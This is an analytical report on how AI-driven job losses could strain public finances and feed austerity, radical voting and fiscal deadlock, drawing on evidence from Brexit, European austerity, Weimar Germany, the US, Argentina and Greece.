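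Areas with deep cuts differ from other areas in many ways, so the more convincing part of his study follows individuals, using a survey of 40,000 households that interviewed the same people each year. One reform cut housing benefit for social tenants judged to have a spare bedroom. After it took effect, these tenants became more likely to support UKIP and to say that public officials didn't care about them. Support for the Conservatives, who led the government, fell among people who lost benefits. Comparing the same people over time rules out fixed differences between claimants and other people as the explanation, though something else that hit claimants in the same years could also have contributed.

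Fetzer goes further and concludes that without austerity, support for leaving the EU in 2016 would have been at least 6 points lower, enough to reverse Leave's 3.8-point win. This conclusion is weaker because it relies on the close match between areas' UKIP and Leave votes, and many people voted Leave without ever supporting UKIP. In *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), Fetzer recalls that an investment analyst asked him to retract the paper, claiming there had been no austerity at all, which is hard to reconcile with the district figures.

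British workers with few qualifications had been falling behind for years, and until 2010 rising benefits made up part of the difference. Support for UKIP grew in their areas only after the benefits shrank. Fetzer interprets this timing as evidence that austerity activated grievances the labour market had already created. This implies that job losses from AI may cause limited political damage while displaced workers keep receiving support, and much more if that support stops.

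The British case allows a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Fetzer cites an estimate that the vote to leave had cost £19.3 billion in lost output by the end of 2017, about 18 months after the referendum. Taxes take roughly 35 percent of British GDP, so the treasury lost nearly £7 billion. At the projected rate of £18.9 billion a year, the cuts saved about £28 billion over the same period. Even if austerity caused the whole Brexit vote, lost revenue offset only about a quarter of the saving. The loop's gain over that period was therefore well below 1, though the costs of leaving continued after 2017.

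Studies of other countries have found similar effects. Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa, in *The Political Costs of Austerity* (2023), studied more than 200 elections in European regions and found that a 1 percent cut in regional public spending raised the vote share of extreme parties by about 3 percentage points. That estimate can't hold for large cuts, since a 10 percent cut would add 30 points. Turnout also fell, and the vote split among more parties. Baccini and Sattler found that austerity in Europe since the 1990s increased populist votes in regions with many low-skilled, manufacturing or routine jobs but had little effect elsewhere, which fits Fetzer's account of two causes that are worse together.

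Fetzer cites work by Alesina and colleagues, and by Arias and Stasavage, that found no political harm to governments that cut spending. Their results may differ from others partly because the studies measure different things. A government can survive an election in which the radical vote doubles, and national elections every four or five years provide too little data to detect a grievance that affects only a minority.

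### Budget cuts and unrest

Voters can also protest between elections. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and Anarchy*, compared budgets with unrest across Europe from 1919 to 2008. Their measure of unrest includes demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions. Such events are rare in normal years, according to The Monkey Cage's *Do Austerity Measures Increase the Risk of Social Chaos?* (2011). Unrest was more common when governments cut spending, even after adjustment for the business cycle, so recessions alone don't explain the link.

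Tax rises had only small effects. This is a reason to cover a revenue loss with a broad tax, such as the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood prefer, rather than by cutting benefits. But tax rises can still lead to protests. France's "yellow vest" protests of 2018, which came after the period of the study, began over a fuel tax.

Some details are less certain than the main result. The 2020 version reports that cuts lead to unrest only in democracies and that peer-to-peer media strengthen the effect. An earlier version, *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2011), found similar responses in democracies and autocracies and no such role for the media.

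The earlier version also reported that governments quickly reversed fiscal policy after unrest. In the AI loop, a reversal restores households' benefits, so they keep spending. But the deficit that led to the cuts remains, and lenders have learned that the government can't close it by cutting benefits, which makes that part of the loop worse.

### After financial crises

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch's *Going to Extremes* (2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, the vote share of far-right parties rose by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent to 13. Governing majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, even when they were severe.

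The finding bears most directly on the case where AI disappoints investors and the debts behind the data centres go bad. A slow loss of office jobs without a banking crisis would look more like the recessions in their data, which did less political harm. (Weimar Germany and Greece are the extreme cases of a financial collapse followed by austerity.)

These effects also fade, mostly within a decade. Autor and colleagues report a similar finding by Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, that polarisation in Congress after financial crises was temporary. But a decade is longer than the near term, so the recovery could come too late to help a government that has to pass an emergency budget in the second or third year.

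### Identity, immigration and staying at home

Many political scientists think economics is a secondary cause of radical voting. *Sovereignty of what and for whom?*, a study of Italian parties, treats fear of immigration and hostility to the European Union as the main causes of the radical-right vote. A Dutch study, *Exposure to asylum seekers and changing support for the radical right*, cites a review of about 100 studies in which worries about immigration's cultural effects mattered more than worries about personal finances. Even Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, which takes the economic argument seriously, attributes at most a third of the rise of extremism in Europe to economic uncertainty, with automation playing a secondary part.

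Anelli and colleagues have a partial answer, because their effect remains after they control for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status. If anything, these controls may hide part of the effect, since losing a job can make people more hostile to immigrants. In an experiment they cite, participants who had to choose whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring, although no immigrant had caused the automation. The two explanations therefore overlap, and economic distress may determine when people act on an identity they already had. Countries could so respond very differently to the same job losses, depending on which resentments their politicians can use.

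Displaced workers may also give up on politics. People whose jobs are at risk of automation are less likely to vote, and Gabriel and colleagues found lower turnout after austerity. However, Autor and colleagues found that turnout rose where imports destroyed jobs.

Suppose a radical party has 15 percent support, AI displaces a tenth of voters, and support among the displaced rises to 35 percent. The party's national share goes up by 2 points, or by only 1 if half of the displaced stop voting. The 20-point shift assumed here is far larger than those in the robot studies, so displaced workers probably can't transform an election unless their families and neighbours react too or the margin was already thin. Politicians also have less reason to protect the benefits of people who don't vote.

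### Whether displaced graduates would react the same way

The workers in these studies mostly had no degree. Anelli and colleagues stress that graduates gained from earlier automation, so there is little data on how they vote when technology hurts them. Office work is more exposed to AI than factory work, and the clearest gap so far is among young people in jobs such as programming.

Graduates vote more than other people and know better how to organise a campaign or bring a lawsuit, so a displaced lawyer may have more political influence than a displaced welder. Peter Turchin, who studies the collapse of states, sees a surplus of educated people without suitable posts as a classic source of instability. It is less clear whom the lawyer would support. Left-wing parties have attracted many professionals through their liberal social values, so she might turn to a party that offers redistribution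 instead of to the radical right. In that case, the demand for compensation could find a political outlet that it lacked among European factory workers.

The political reaction to AI job losses may be weaker than the reaction to trade. Autor and colleagues think trade had such strong political effects because it hurt an identifiable group in particular towns, whereas technology has affected both rich cities and factory towns. Job losses from AI have so far come mostly through reduced hiring, and a graduate who gets no reply to her applications has no visible event to blame, such as a factory closing. Many of the exposed jobs are also in large cities, where one party often wins easily and a shift of a few points in the vote would change few seats. But layoffs at a few well-known employers would be much more visible, and AI companies are easier to blame than "technology".

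Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives a reason to expect a stronger political reaction to AI job losses than to earlier automation. Earlier machines took over physical tasks, and workers could move up to jobs that required more thinking. If AI can do most thinking too, he argues, there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". People who have spent years on a qualification that no longer leads to a job have less reason to be patient than people who expect to recover their position.

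### What the public thinks of AI

Even before chatbots, roughly three-quarters of Europeans feared that machines would take people's jobs. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* (2020) found that 87.5 percent of Europeans with little education agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, over 20 percentage points more than among graduates.

Public opinion about AI remains unsettled. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62 percent of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers within 20 years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. He calls this wishful thinking. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a political science paper from May 2026, describes almost the opposite pattern, in which many people fear that AI may displace them, yet a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect.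 It also reports that answers vary by age group and with how a survey frames the question, which may explain the contradiction.

The paper suggests that voters are unsure who will lose out because models that predict which occupations are most vulnerable disagree widely. This gives politicians a lot of room to influence what voters believe. It also makes current polls a poor guide to what people would do after a year of large job losses.

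Local votes are firmer evidence of hostility to data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on them, by a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, and the industry lost almost all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. The votes show that a campaign against AI infrastructure can win, but they provide little evidence about anger over jobs.

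### How anger could slow the loop

Political anger can also lead governments to expand social support. Carvalho credits the threat of socialist revolution with the creation of the welfare state, as advanced economies introduced unemployment insurance, pensions and public health care to keep the peace after industrialisation. If displaced workers won similar support now, their spending would recover and the loop would weaken. Firms that automate may be able to fund that support. Colantone pointed out in Bocconi University's summary that imports destroyed whole industrial districts, while firms that buy robots tend to prosper and can in principle pay for redistribution.

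Political and economic elites may not want to share the gains from AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's huge need for capital has concentrated wealth and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. Carvalho fears that elites who no longer need workers or soldiers will have no reason to share anything. His scenario assumes far more capable AI and robots than a near-term crisis would require, and politicians will still need votes in the early 2030s. Time is the more immediate difficulty, because welfare states took decades to build, and the cycle of job losses, strained budgets and political fragmentation could repeat several times before a new programme paid anyone.

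Voters might instead try to slow AI down. The Luddites smashed machines in 1811–13 without stopping the factories, but they had no vote. In a 2017 Pew survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 85 percent of Americans favoured restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. Bans on data centres would work less directly, by making computing scarcer and more expensive, and much of the construction would move to another county or country. Limits on replacing workers with AI would do more to protect jobs, but they would also reduce the growth that keeps federal debt down in Dynan and colleagues' projections. A country that slowed AI to save jobs would therefore have less money to help the people who lost theirs anyway.

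## How political fragmentation could weaken the response

Someone has to pay for whatever voters want done about lost jobs. Parties can agree that a deficit must close while each waits for another party's supporters to bear the cost. If fragmentation lengthens that wait, help reaches displaced workers late, lenders charge more, and firms invest and hire less, which adds to the original job losses. Economists have studied such delays for decades, but no country has yet lost enough jobs to AI to test whether AI job losses would lead to them.

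### A war of attrition

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) examines why countries keep policies that everyone knows can't last. Much like the AI loop, its model starts with a shock that reduces tax revenue. The government covers the gap partly by borrowing and partly by harmful means such as printing money. Only a tax rise can stop the debt from growing. Either of two groups can block it, and whichever gives in pays more than half of the new taxes, a share called *α*.

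Each group knows how much the instability hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other. At first, each sees a fair chance that the other will soon give in. As time passes, each learns that its opponent is tougher than it had hoped, and that chance falls. A group gives in when the expected gain from waiting no longer exceeds the cost. Scaled to the size of the debt, that happens when

*p*(2*α* − 1) = *γr*(*θ* + ½ − *α*).

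Here *p* is the yearly chance that the other side gives in, *r* is the interest rate, *γ* is the share of the deficit that the government covers by harmful means, and *θ* measures how much those means hurt the group.

Suppose *r* is 4 percent, *γ* is one half and *θ* is 1. If the loser pays 60 percent of the new taxes, the group holds out until *p* falls to 9 percent. If the loser pays 90 percent, the group holds out until *p* falls to 1.5 percent, because winning saves it more and giving in costs it more. If the two sides split the taxes equally, neither can gain by winning, so they settle at once. They would also settle at once if each knew how much the other was suffering, because the weaker side would know it would lose.

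AI could spread gains and losses very unequally. A tax on capital would fall on the owners who gained, a consumption tax would also fall on pensioners, and benefit cuts would fall on people who had just lost their jobs. *The Debt Reckoning* (2026), an issue of the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, notes that people accept painful reforms more readily when they think the burden is fair.

Delaying action on the budget can seem to do little harm for years. In the earlier example of a country with worried lenders, debt rose from 100 to about 123 percent of GDP in five years. If the interest rate is one point above the growth rate, that increase in debt raises the surplus before interest payments needed to keep debt steady as a share of GDP only from 1.0 to 1.2 percent of GDP. But if lenders then demand an interest rate two points higher, the required surplus rises to 3.7 percent. A politician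 who delays may spare her party a fight but leave her successor to make this much larger adjustment in an emergency.

Alesina and Drazen also note that the plan that finally passes often resembles one that failed earlier. France's successful programme of 1926 was close to one from 1924, and Israel's of 1985 contained much that its government had already rejected. In France in 1926 and Italy in 1922–24, the deadlock ended when the right consolidated power, under Mussolini in Italy's case, and workers bore most of the cost. The way a deadlock ends may therefore harm displaced workers and democracy.

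### Do divided governments repair budgets later?

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi tested the model in *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), using data from rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They defined a deficit crisis as a deficit of at least 4.75 percent of GDP, which put a country in the worst quarter of the sample. Unified governments, where the executive's party also controlled the legislature, cut their deficits by an average of 1.40 points of GDP in the year after a crisis. Divided governments cut theirs by 0.78 points, although they started with slightly larger deficits. In these data, division slows deficit reduction after a crisis, but crises were about equally common under both kinds of government.

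The extra delay is modest. A gap of 0.6 points of GDP matters to a treasury but would not cause a default on its own. These are also simple averages, which don't adjust for other ways that countries with divided governments may differ.

Studies disagree about whether political fragmentation increases ordinary deficits. Volkerink and de Haan (2001), in *Fragmented Government Effects on Fiscal Policy*, found larger deficits under fragmented governments in 22 rich countries, and Crivelli, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Fragmented Politics and Public Debt*, found that fragmentation was associated with higher debt across 92 countries. But *Economic, Political and Institutional Determinants of Budget Deficits in the European Union* found no significant role for fragmentation between 1971 and 2006, though stable governments ran smaller deficits. De Haan, Sturm and Beekhuis (1999), in *The Weak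 Government Thesis*, studied budgets after economic shocks, the closest case to AI job losses. They found that debt growth depended on the number of parties in government but not on the type of government.

*Fiscal Performance of Minority Governments* (Potrafke, 2019) found that minority governments in 23 rich countries ran an average deficit of 0.1 percent of GDP, compared with 2.4 percent under majority governments. Much of that gap probably reflects how common minority governments are in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and it disappears once Potrafke controls for country and other factors. The study still shows that a government without a majority can manage its budget, especially where parties are used to making deals. *Political fragmentation* (de Haan and Sturm, 2025) reviewed the whole literature and found mixed results.

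Fragmentation may also weaken a policy after it has passed. *Fiscal Multipliers and Political Fragmentation* (Gabriel, Klein and Nöller, 2025) covers 16 rich countries from 1978 to 2019 and measures fragmentation by the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. A parliament where four parties hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the seats scores 3.3, roughly the median in the paper's data.

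In countries with less fragmented parliaments, a budget change worth 1 percent of GDP moved output by about 1.1 percent at once and more than 1.4 percent after a year. In countries with more fragmented parliaments, the immediate effect was less than half as large, and the effect stayed well below 1 percent. Confidence, consumption and investment responded only when fragmentation was low. A fragmented country would therefore have to spend over twice as much for the same immediate boost to demand.

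This finding is direct evidence that fragmentation weakens the response. Because most of the budget changes were tax rises or spending cuts, it also means that austerity does less damage to output in fragmented countries. The evidence on spending increases comes mainly from a separate check using military budgets, which gave a similar result. The share of seats held by extreme parties made no difference, so a radical party's gains matter here only if they split parliament further.

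### Three recent tests

No party or alliance has held a majority in France's National Assembly since the election of summer 2024.

| Budget for | What the Assembly did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Removed Michel Barnier's government in December 2024 | Passed in February 2025 |
| 2026 | Removed François Bayrou's government in September 2025 over his savings plan | Passed in February 2026 |
| 2027 | Rejected the state budget on 4 November 2026 | Still in parliament in early December |

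France's National Assembly unanimously rejected the state budget in November, according to Boursorama's *L'Assemblée rejette sèchement le budget de l'État, le texte envoyé au Sénat* (2026). Deputies had first amended the text so heavily that it would have widened the deficit by €20.7 billion, or about 0.7 percent of GDP, according to Lecaussin's *Budget* (2026), an article on a free-market site. They could vote for the measures their supporters liked without taking responsibility for the total. Journal du Net's *Les députés rejettent unanimement le projet de budget 2027* (2026) notes that rejecting the budget and passing it to the Senate has become common since 2024.

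The French Senate hasn't met the deficit target either, partly because pensions will keep rising with prices, according to Journal du Net's *Les sénateurs n'arrivent pas à atteindre l'objectif d'économies budgétaires* (2026). Panousis (2026), in *Ανάσα για τη γαλλική κυβέρνηση*, puts the 2026 deficit at 5.4 percent, which would count as a crisis in Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi's data. Before Bayrou fell, Stratfor's *French Debt Soars As Parliament Unlikely To Reach Fiscal Consolidation* (2025) predicted that neither he nor a successor would act forcefully. The presidential election due in spring 2027 gives all sides another reason to wait, since it may leave them in a stronger position.

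France can still get round the deadlock. On 2 December, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu took a first formal step towards forcing the budget through without a vote, according to The Straits Times' *French PM takes step towards passing budget without a vote* (2026). Article 49.3 of the constitution allows this unless the Assembly then removes the government. *Budget 2027* (Barbarit, 2026) also discusses ordinances, which the government issues itself, and a special law, which keeps taxes and basic spending going. By the definition used here, France's legislature is therefore under strain, but the state continues to pay its bills. A special law is poorly suited to a labour shock, though, because it mostly continues last year's policies.

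The US has fewer ways round a deadlock. Much of the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and food aid for about 42 million people stopped or arrived late. The statistics agency couldn't run its October household survey, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that month. The CBO estimated that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost about $11 billion in output, or 0.04 percent of GDP. That is tiny, but losing the unemployment figures could do more harm at a time when workers were being displaced quickly.

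Disputes over the debt limit are more dangerous, because Congress could cause a default even while investors were willing to lend. In 2011, Congress raised the limit at the last moment, and government auditors estimated that the delay had added $1.3 billion to that year's borrowing costs. In 2023, it voted to suspend the limit four days before the Treasury expected to run short of money. Both disputes ended in time, which supports the view that politicians give in when the harm becomes immediate. But each side may also conclude that the other will always give in.

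Britain reversed course much faster. On 23 September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an independent forecast. Interest rates on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. Pension funds that had borrowed against such bonds had to sell them, which pushed rates up further. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September but said it would stop on 14 October. The government had dropped nearly all the tax cuts by 17 October, and Truss announced her resignation three days later.

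Her party's comfortable majority had allowed the mistake, but it also let the party reverse the policy without bargaining with anyone. The Bank's deadline probably helped too, since in Alesina and Drazen's model, anything that makes instability more bearable lengthens the wait. But cancelling tax cuts that people have barely received is much easier than cutting pensions or raising taxes to replace revenue lost to AI.

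### Populist governments and central banks

Voters can also end a deadlock by giving a populist leader a clear majority. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020 in *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023). After 15 years, GDP per person was about 10 percent lower than in a comparison built from similar countries without populist rule. This shortfall tended to come with trade barriers, rising debt and weaker courts.

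If the loss built up evenly, it would reach only 3 or 4 percent after five years. Countries also tend to elect populists when something is already wrong. The comparison matches countries on their earlier economic record, but it can't fully rule out hidden problems that would have slowed growth under any leader.

Leaders short of money may also press the central bank to keep interest rates low. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19 percent in September 2021 to 8.5 percent in early 2023, while inflation peaked above 85 percent. In August 2025, US President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, who challenged the decision in court.

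In a slump caused by AI, low interest rates might be the right policy anyway, so political pressure for them would do little harm at first. The harm would come later, if lenders suspected that the government wanted inflation to shrink its debts. They would demand higher long-term rates, making it harder for the central bank to support demand, and supporting demand is one of the most powerful ways to slow the loop.

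### Three ways back to job losses

Political fragmentation could weaken the response most directly by delaying support. Deadlock doesn't usually stop existing unemployment benefits, because they run without a new law, but it can stop governments from extending them. In the US, regular benefits last about six months in most states. When Congress failed to renew an emergency extension at the end of 2013, about 1.3 million people lost their payments at once. People who lose benefits this way cut their spending, and Fetzer's British evidence suggests that some would also turn to radical parties. Economists have measured these effects for earlier benefit cuts. The claim that AI would cause similar delays is an inference, but a reasonable one, because people whose old jobs no longer exist may need support for longer than existing rules allow.

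The effect on borrowing costs is easier to measure and has so far been small. The gap between French and German ten-year interest rates widened by roughly 0.3 points in 2024. With French debt at about 115 percent of GDP, a lasting increase of that size would cost 0.35 percent of GDP a year once France had replaced all its older, cheaper debt. If AI reduced revenue by 1.6 percent of GDP and caused a deadlock like the French one, higher interest costs would add about a fifth to the original loss, and only after many years, so this route alone has a gain far below 1. Rates can move much further in a few days, as they did in Britain, so the estimate holds only while lenders stay calm.

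Firms may also put off investment and hiring when they can't predict taxes or regulation. Gabriel, Klein and Nöller found that investment didn't respond to budget changes under high fragmentation, which fits this, but they didn't measure hiring or AI use. An uncertain firm might buy AI instead of hiring staff it may later have to dismiss. Or it might delay buying AI, which would slow displacement and weaken the loop. Nobody has measured which response is more common.

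### AI inside the administration

A government that agrees on a policy still has to carry it out, and AI could make that harder. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that agencies have long relied on the effort it takes to write an appeal or a records request to keep the number they receive manageable. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with records requests, and places such as Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. AI lets one person produce many plausible and distinct submissions with almost no effort, and agencies often have a legal duty to process each one.

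For example, a benefits agency might be able to handle 10,000 cases a week, with a three-week wait. If AI-written appeals push new cases to 12,000 a week, the backlog grows by 2,000 a week, and the wait reaches ten weeks after about eight months. Strict filters would shorten the queue but reject some genuine claimants. Fees or more complicated forms would discourage the people least able to cope with them. Some of the extra appeals would be justified, because AI can help people claim money the state owes them.

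Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure backlogs. They accept that agencies can use AI to sort submissions, but warn that a biased system would decide whose claims get attention. If AI let the same staff handle a fifth more cases, the backlog in the example would never form. According to Finance & Development, AI should also help tax offices find unpaid tax and reduce their costs. The gains could be largest in developing countries, which lose about 3 percent of GDP to unpaid value-added tax.

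The balance between claimants and agencies may depend on who adopts AI first. A claimant can use a chatbot the day she loses her job, while an agency has to buy a system, test it and train its staff. That takes money, which is harder to get when the legislature can't pass a budget.

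## What happened when such shocks coincided before

Germany and the United States in the early 1930s, Argentina in 2001–02 and Greece after 2010 all lost jobs, tax revenue and stable majorities at the same time. At the worst point, roughly a quarter of workers or more were unemployed in each country, but democracy ended only in Germany.

The German figures in the table come from Ho, Lin and Yeh's *The Borchardt Hypothesis* (2022). Estimates of the fall in Argentina's output range from nearly 20 percent, in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), to 28 percent, in *Argentina's Economic Crisis* (2003) by Saxton, a US congressman. The lower figure comes from comparing whole years, while Saxton probably compares the best quarter with the worst.

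| | Germany, 1928–33 | United States, 1929–33 | Argentina, 1998–2003 | Greece, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 30 percent | About 25 percent | About 24 percent | About 27 percent |
| Fall in output | 26 percent | About 26 percent | 20–28 percent | About 25 percent from 2008 |
| Public finances | Reparations, foreign debts and no new loans | Federal government could still borrow cheaply | Debt of 62 percent of GDP, much of it in dollars | Debt above 125 percent of GDP, then rescue loans |
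| Currency | Stayed on gold | Left gold in 1933 | Left its dollar peg in 2002 | Stayed in the euro |
| Party system | Nazis rose from under 3 to 37 percent | Democrats became the majority party | Radicals collapsed, Peronists survived | Socialists collapsed, radical left took their place |
| What failed | Parliament, banks, then democracy | Thousands of banks, some local governments | Treasury, banks, presidency | Treasury and banks, briefly |
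| What held | Civil service, tax collection | Congress, courts, elections | Elections, civilian control of the army | Elections, courts |
| Output back at its old peak | 1936 | 1936 | 2005 | Not by 2024 |

Germany and the United States suffered almost the same fall in output, so the size of the shock cannot explain why only Germany became a dictatorship.

### Germany under Brüning

Germany's parliament stopped governing well before the slump reached its worst point. On 27 March 1930, when unemployment was about half what it would be two years later, a broad coalition broke up. The chronology *The Weimar Republic* attributes this mainly to a dispute over cuts to unemployment benefits. The right wing of a pro-business party and the left wing of the Social Democrats rejected every compromise. According to German History in Documents and Images, no later government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's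 first democracy, had a parliamentary majority.

The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, governed by emergency decree. *Fatal Austerity* (Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues, 2024) describes five austerity decrees between July 1930 and December 1931 that cut public salaries, pensions and unemployment benefits, raised taxes on income, beer and tobacco, and stopped the construction of public buildings. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932, when it became the largest party in parliament.

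In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues tested whether the cuts helped the Nazis. They followed about 100 cities and 1,000 districts through the four elections from 1930 to 1933 and compared each place with itself over time. The Nazi vote rose more where spending fell more or tax rates rose more. One standard deviation more austerity (roughly the gap between an average place and one hit harder than five-sixths of the others) went with a Nazi vote a quarter to half a standard deviation higher.

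The slump could have both emptied a city's budget and angered its voters, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues looked at how much cities had relied on national transfers in 1929, since the most reliant stood to lose most when Brüning cut them, regardless of local conditions. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different state budgets. Both methods again linked austerity to the Nazi vote.

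Unemployed people were more likely to turn to the Communists than to the Nazis. The Nazis did better among slightly better-off people, who still had something to lose from tax rises and spending cuts. Tax rises had a larger effect on Nazi support in districts with many civil servants and self-employed people. If AI threatens office work, people who fear losing their jobs may matter as much politically as those who have already lost them.

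These comparisons show where the Nazis gained most, but not how many votes they would have won without austerity. Their vote share first jumped, to 18.3 percent, only seven weeks after the first austerity decree, when few voters can have felt its effects.

Ettmeier and colleagues estimate that Brüning's decrees cut GDP per person by more than 4 percent and put nearly two million more people out of work. That would be about a sixth of the total fall in output but almost half of the rise in unemployment, a mismatch that suggests both figures are rough. Nobody can reconstruct how much money each decree saved, so the researchers' model includes only the month in which Brüning announced it. The researchers also allowed for a banking crisis in the summer of 1931, but with so few months of data, its effects are hard to separate from those of the decrees.

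### Whether Brüning had an alternative

In 1979 the historian Knut Borchardt argued that Brüning had almost no choice. Foreigners had stopped lending, the reparations agreements restricted the central bank, and few people in authority saw a need for government to intervene until mid-1931, when it was too late. According to Voth's (1993) summary, Borchardt also thought deficit spending would not have made the slump milder.

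Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich replied that people in and around the government had proposed ways to expand the economy. In his view, Brüning rejected them because he wanted German hardship to persuade the Allies to end reparations. Brüning's memoirs give this some support, since he wrote that "from the disease we could create our weapon". Other historians think he was trying to reassure creditors by showing that Germany would pay however much hardship it caused.

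Holtfrerich also argued that Germany could have devalued its currency when Britain did, in September 1931. In Ho and colleagues' model of the German economy, letting the currency float would have halved the fall in output between 1930 and 1932, with inflation staying below 5 percent a year. But a weaker currency would also have made foreign debts harder to repay, so they conclude that the policy needed creditors to grant relief or more time. They also find that floating and defaulting without creditors' permission would have been better than staying on gold, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Their model leaves out the currency controls that Germany introduced in July 1931.

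France did propose an international loan that month. Borchardt (2015) answered in *Eine Alternative zu Brünings Sparkurs?* that this loan could not have been used to soften Brüning's policy. The evidence suggests that Brüning had more room to act than Borchardt allowed, but much of it depended on foreign governments. A country that lost tax revenue to AI would face a similar difficulty if its debts were in a currency it couldn't issue.

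The slump did not make the end of German democracy inevitable. Brüning's successor eased austerity in the second half of 1932, the economy began to improve, and the Nazi vote fell to 33.1 percent in November. President Hindenburg still appointed Hitler chancellor two months later.

### Realignment in the United States and Sweden

The American response also began with austerity. President Hoover raised taxes in 1932, during the slump, and Holtfrerich (2015), in *Austerity*, compares Hoover's fiscal policy with Brüning's. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, Chicago paid its teachers months late, and Arkansas defaulted on its bonds. By the definition used here, many institutions failed together, but the federal government did not fail.

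American voters could turn to a large opposition party that accepted the constitution. Franklin Roosevelt won the 1932 election with 57 percent of the vote, and his Democrats won big majorities in Congress. Within weeks of taking office, he had closed every bank, reopened the sound ones and taken the dollar off gold. Congress then paid for relief and public works. Unemployment was still about 14 percent in 1937, counting people on relief work as unemployed, so the recovery was far from complete. But the Democrats controlled the House of Representatives for all but four of the next 62 years. Radical politicians such as Huey Long attracted large followings but never governed the country.

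Sweden contrasts more directly with the German coalition that broke up over benefits. In 1933, nearly a quarter of Swedish trade-union members were unemployed, and the Social Democrats governed without a majority. Their bargain with the farmers' party, which Swedes called the "cow trade", gave farmers protected prices and the unemployed public works jobs at normal wages. Sweden had already left the gold standard in 1931, which made the bargain easier to afford. The Social Democrats then stayed in office almost without a break until 1976.

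### Argentina, 2001–02

Argentina fixed its peso at one US dollar in 1991 to end hyperinflation. This succeeded, but the peg also prevented the central bank from lowering interest rates or letting the currency fall when a recession began in 1998. Public debt reached 62 percent of GDP in 2001, about the same share as Germany's today, but Argentina owed much of it in dollars and to foreigners.

Economists blame different policies for Argentina's crisis. Saxton thinks three big tax rises in 2000–01 turned an ordinary recession into a depression. Levitsky and Murillo (2003), in *Argentina Weathers the Storm*, agree that austerity deepened the slump. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office puts more weight on earlier budgets that were too loose for the dollar peg. Both explanations could be right, since a government that saves too little in a boom may have to raise taxes in a recession.

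In Argentina's congressional election of October 2001, 22 percent of voters cast blank or spoiled ballots. People rushed to move their money abroad, and at the start of December the government limited bank withdrawals. The IMF stopped its lending a few days later. The limits cut the middle class off from its savings and also hurt poor people who relied on cash jobs. Riots broke out on 18 December, and at least two dozen people died as police tried to suppress them. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. His successor announced what was then the largest public default in history and resigned ten days later. On 1 January, Congress chose Eduardo Duhalde, the third president in less than two weeks.

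Duhalde ended the peg, and the peso lost more than 70 percent of its value within weeks. More than half the population was soon living in poverty. Congress tried to impeach the entire Supreme Court, and the judges threatened to retaliate with rulings that would have caused a financial collapse. Argentina in those months is one of the clearest recent cases of synchronised failure, because the bank freeze brought down a president, the default and devaluation paralysed the banks, and the court and Congress each tried to disable the other.

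Argentina's democracy survived the crisis, and voters did not choose an outsider. In the presidential election of April 2003, turnout was 78 percent, only 2.5 percent of ballots were blank or spoiled, and three candidates from the established Peronist party together won 61 percent of the vote. Levitsky and Murillo think the Peronists' local organisations helped, because they still reached poor voters and calmed protests. Duhalde's government also paid a monthly subsidy to more than two million unemployed heads of households. His second economy minister refused to tighten the budget during a depression, and the economy began to recover in late 2002. The army, which had overthrown six civilian governments since 1930, refused to move against the protesters or the government.

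### Greece, 2010–15

Greece lost about as much output as Argentina, but more slowly, and it couldn't devalue because it uses the euro. GDP fell by 6.9 percent in 2011 alone, according to figures cited in Aslanidis (2012). Other euro countries and the IMF lent Greece money on condition that it cut pensions, wages and public jobs. In 2012 private bondholders lost more than half the face value of their bonds. In June 2015 the government missed a payment to the IMF and closed the banks for three weeks, limiting withdrawals to €60 a day. It paid the IMF in July, so this counts as a temporary failure.

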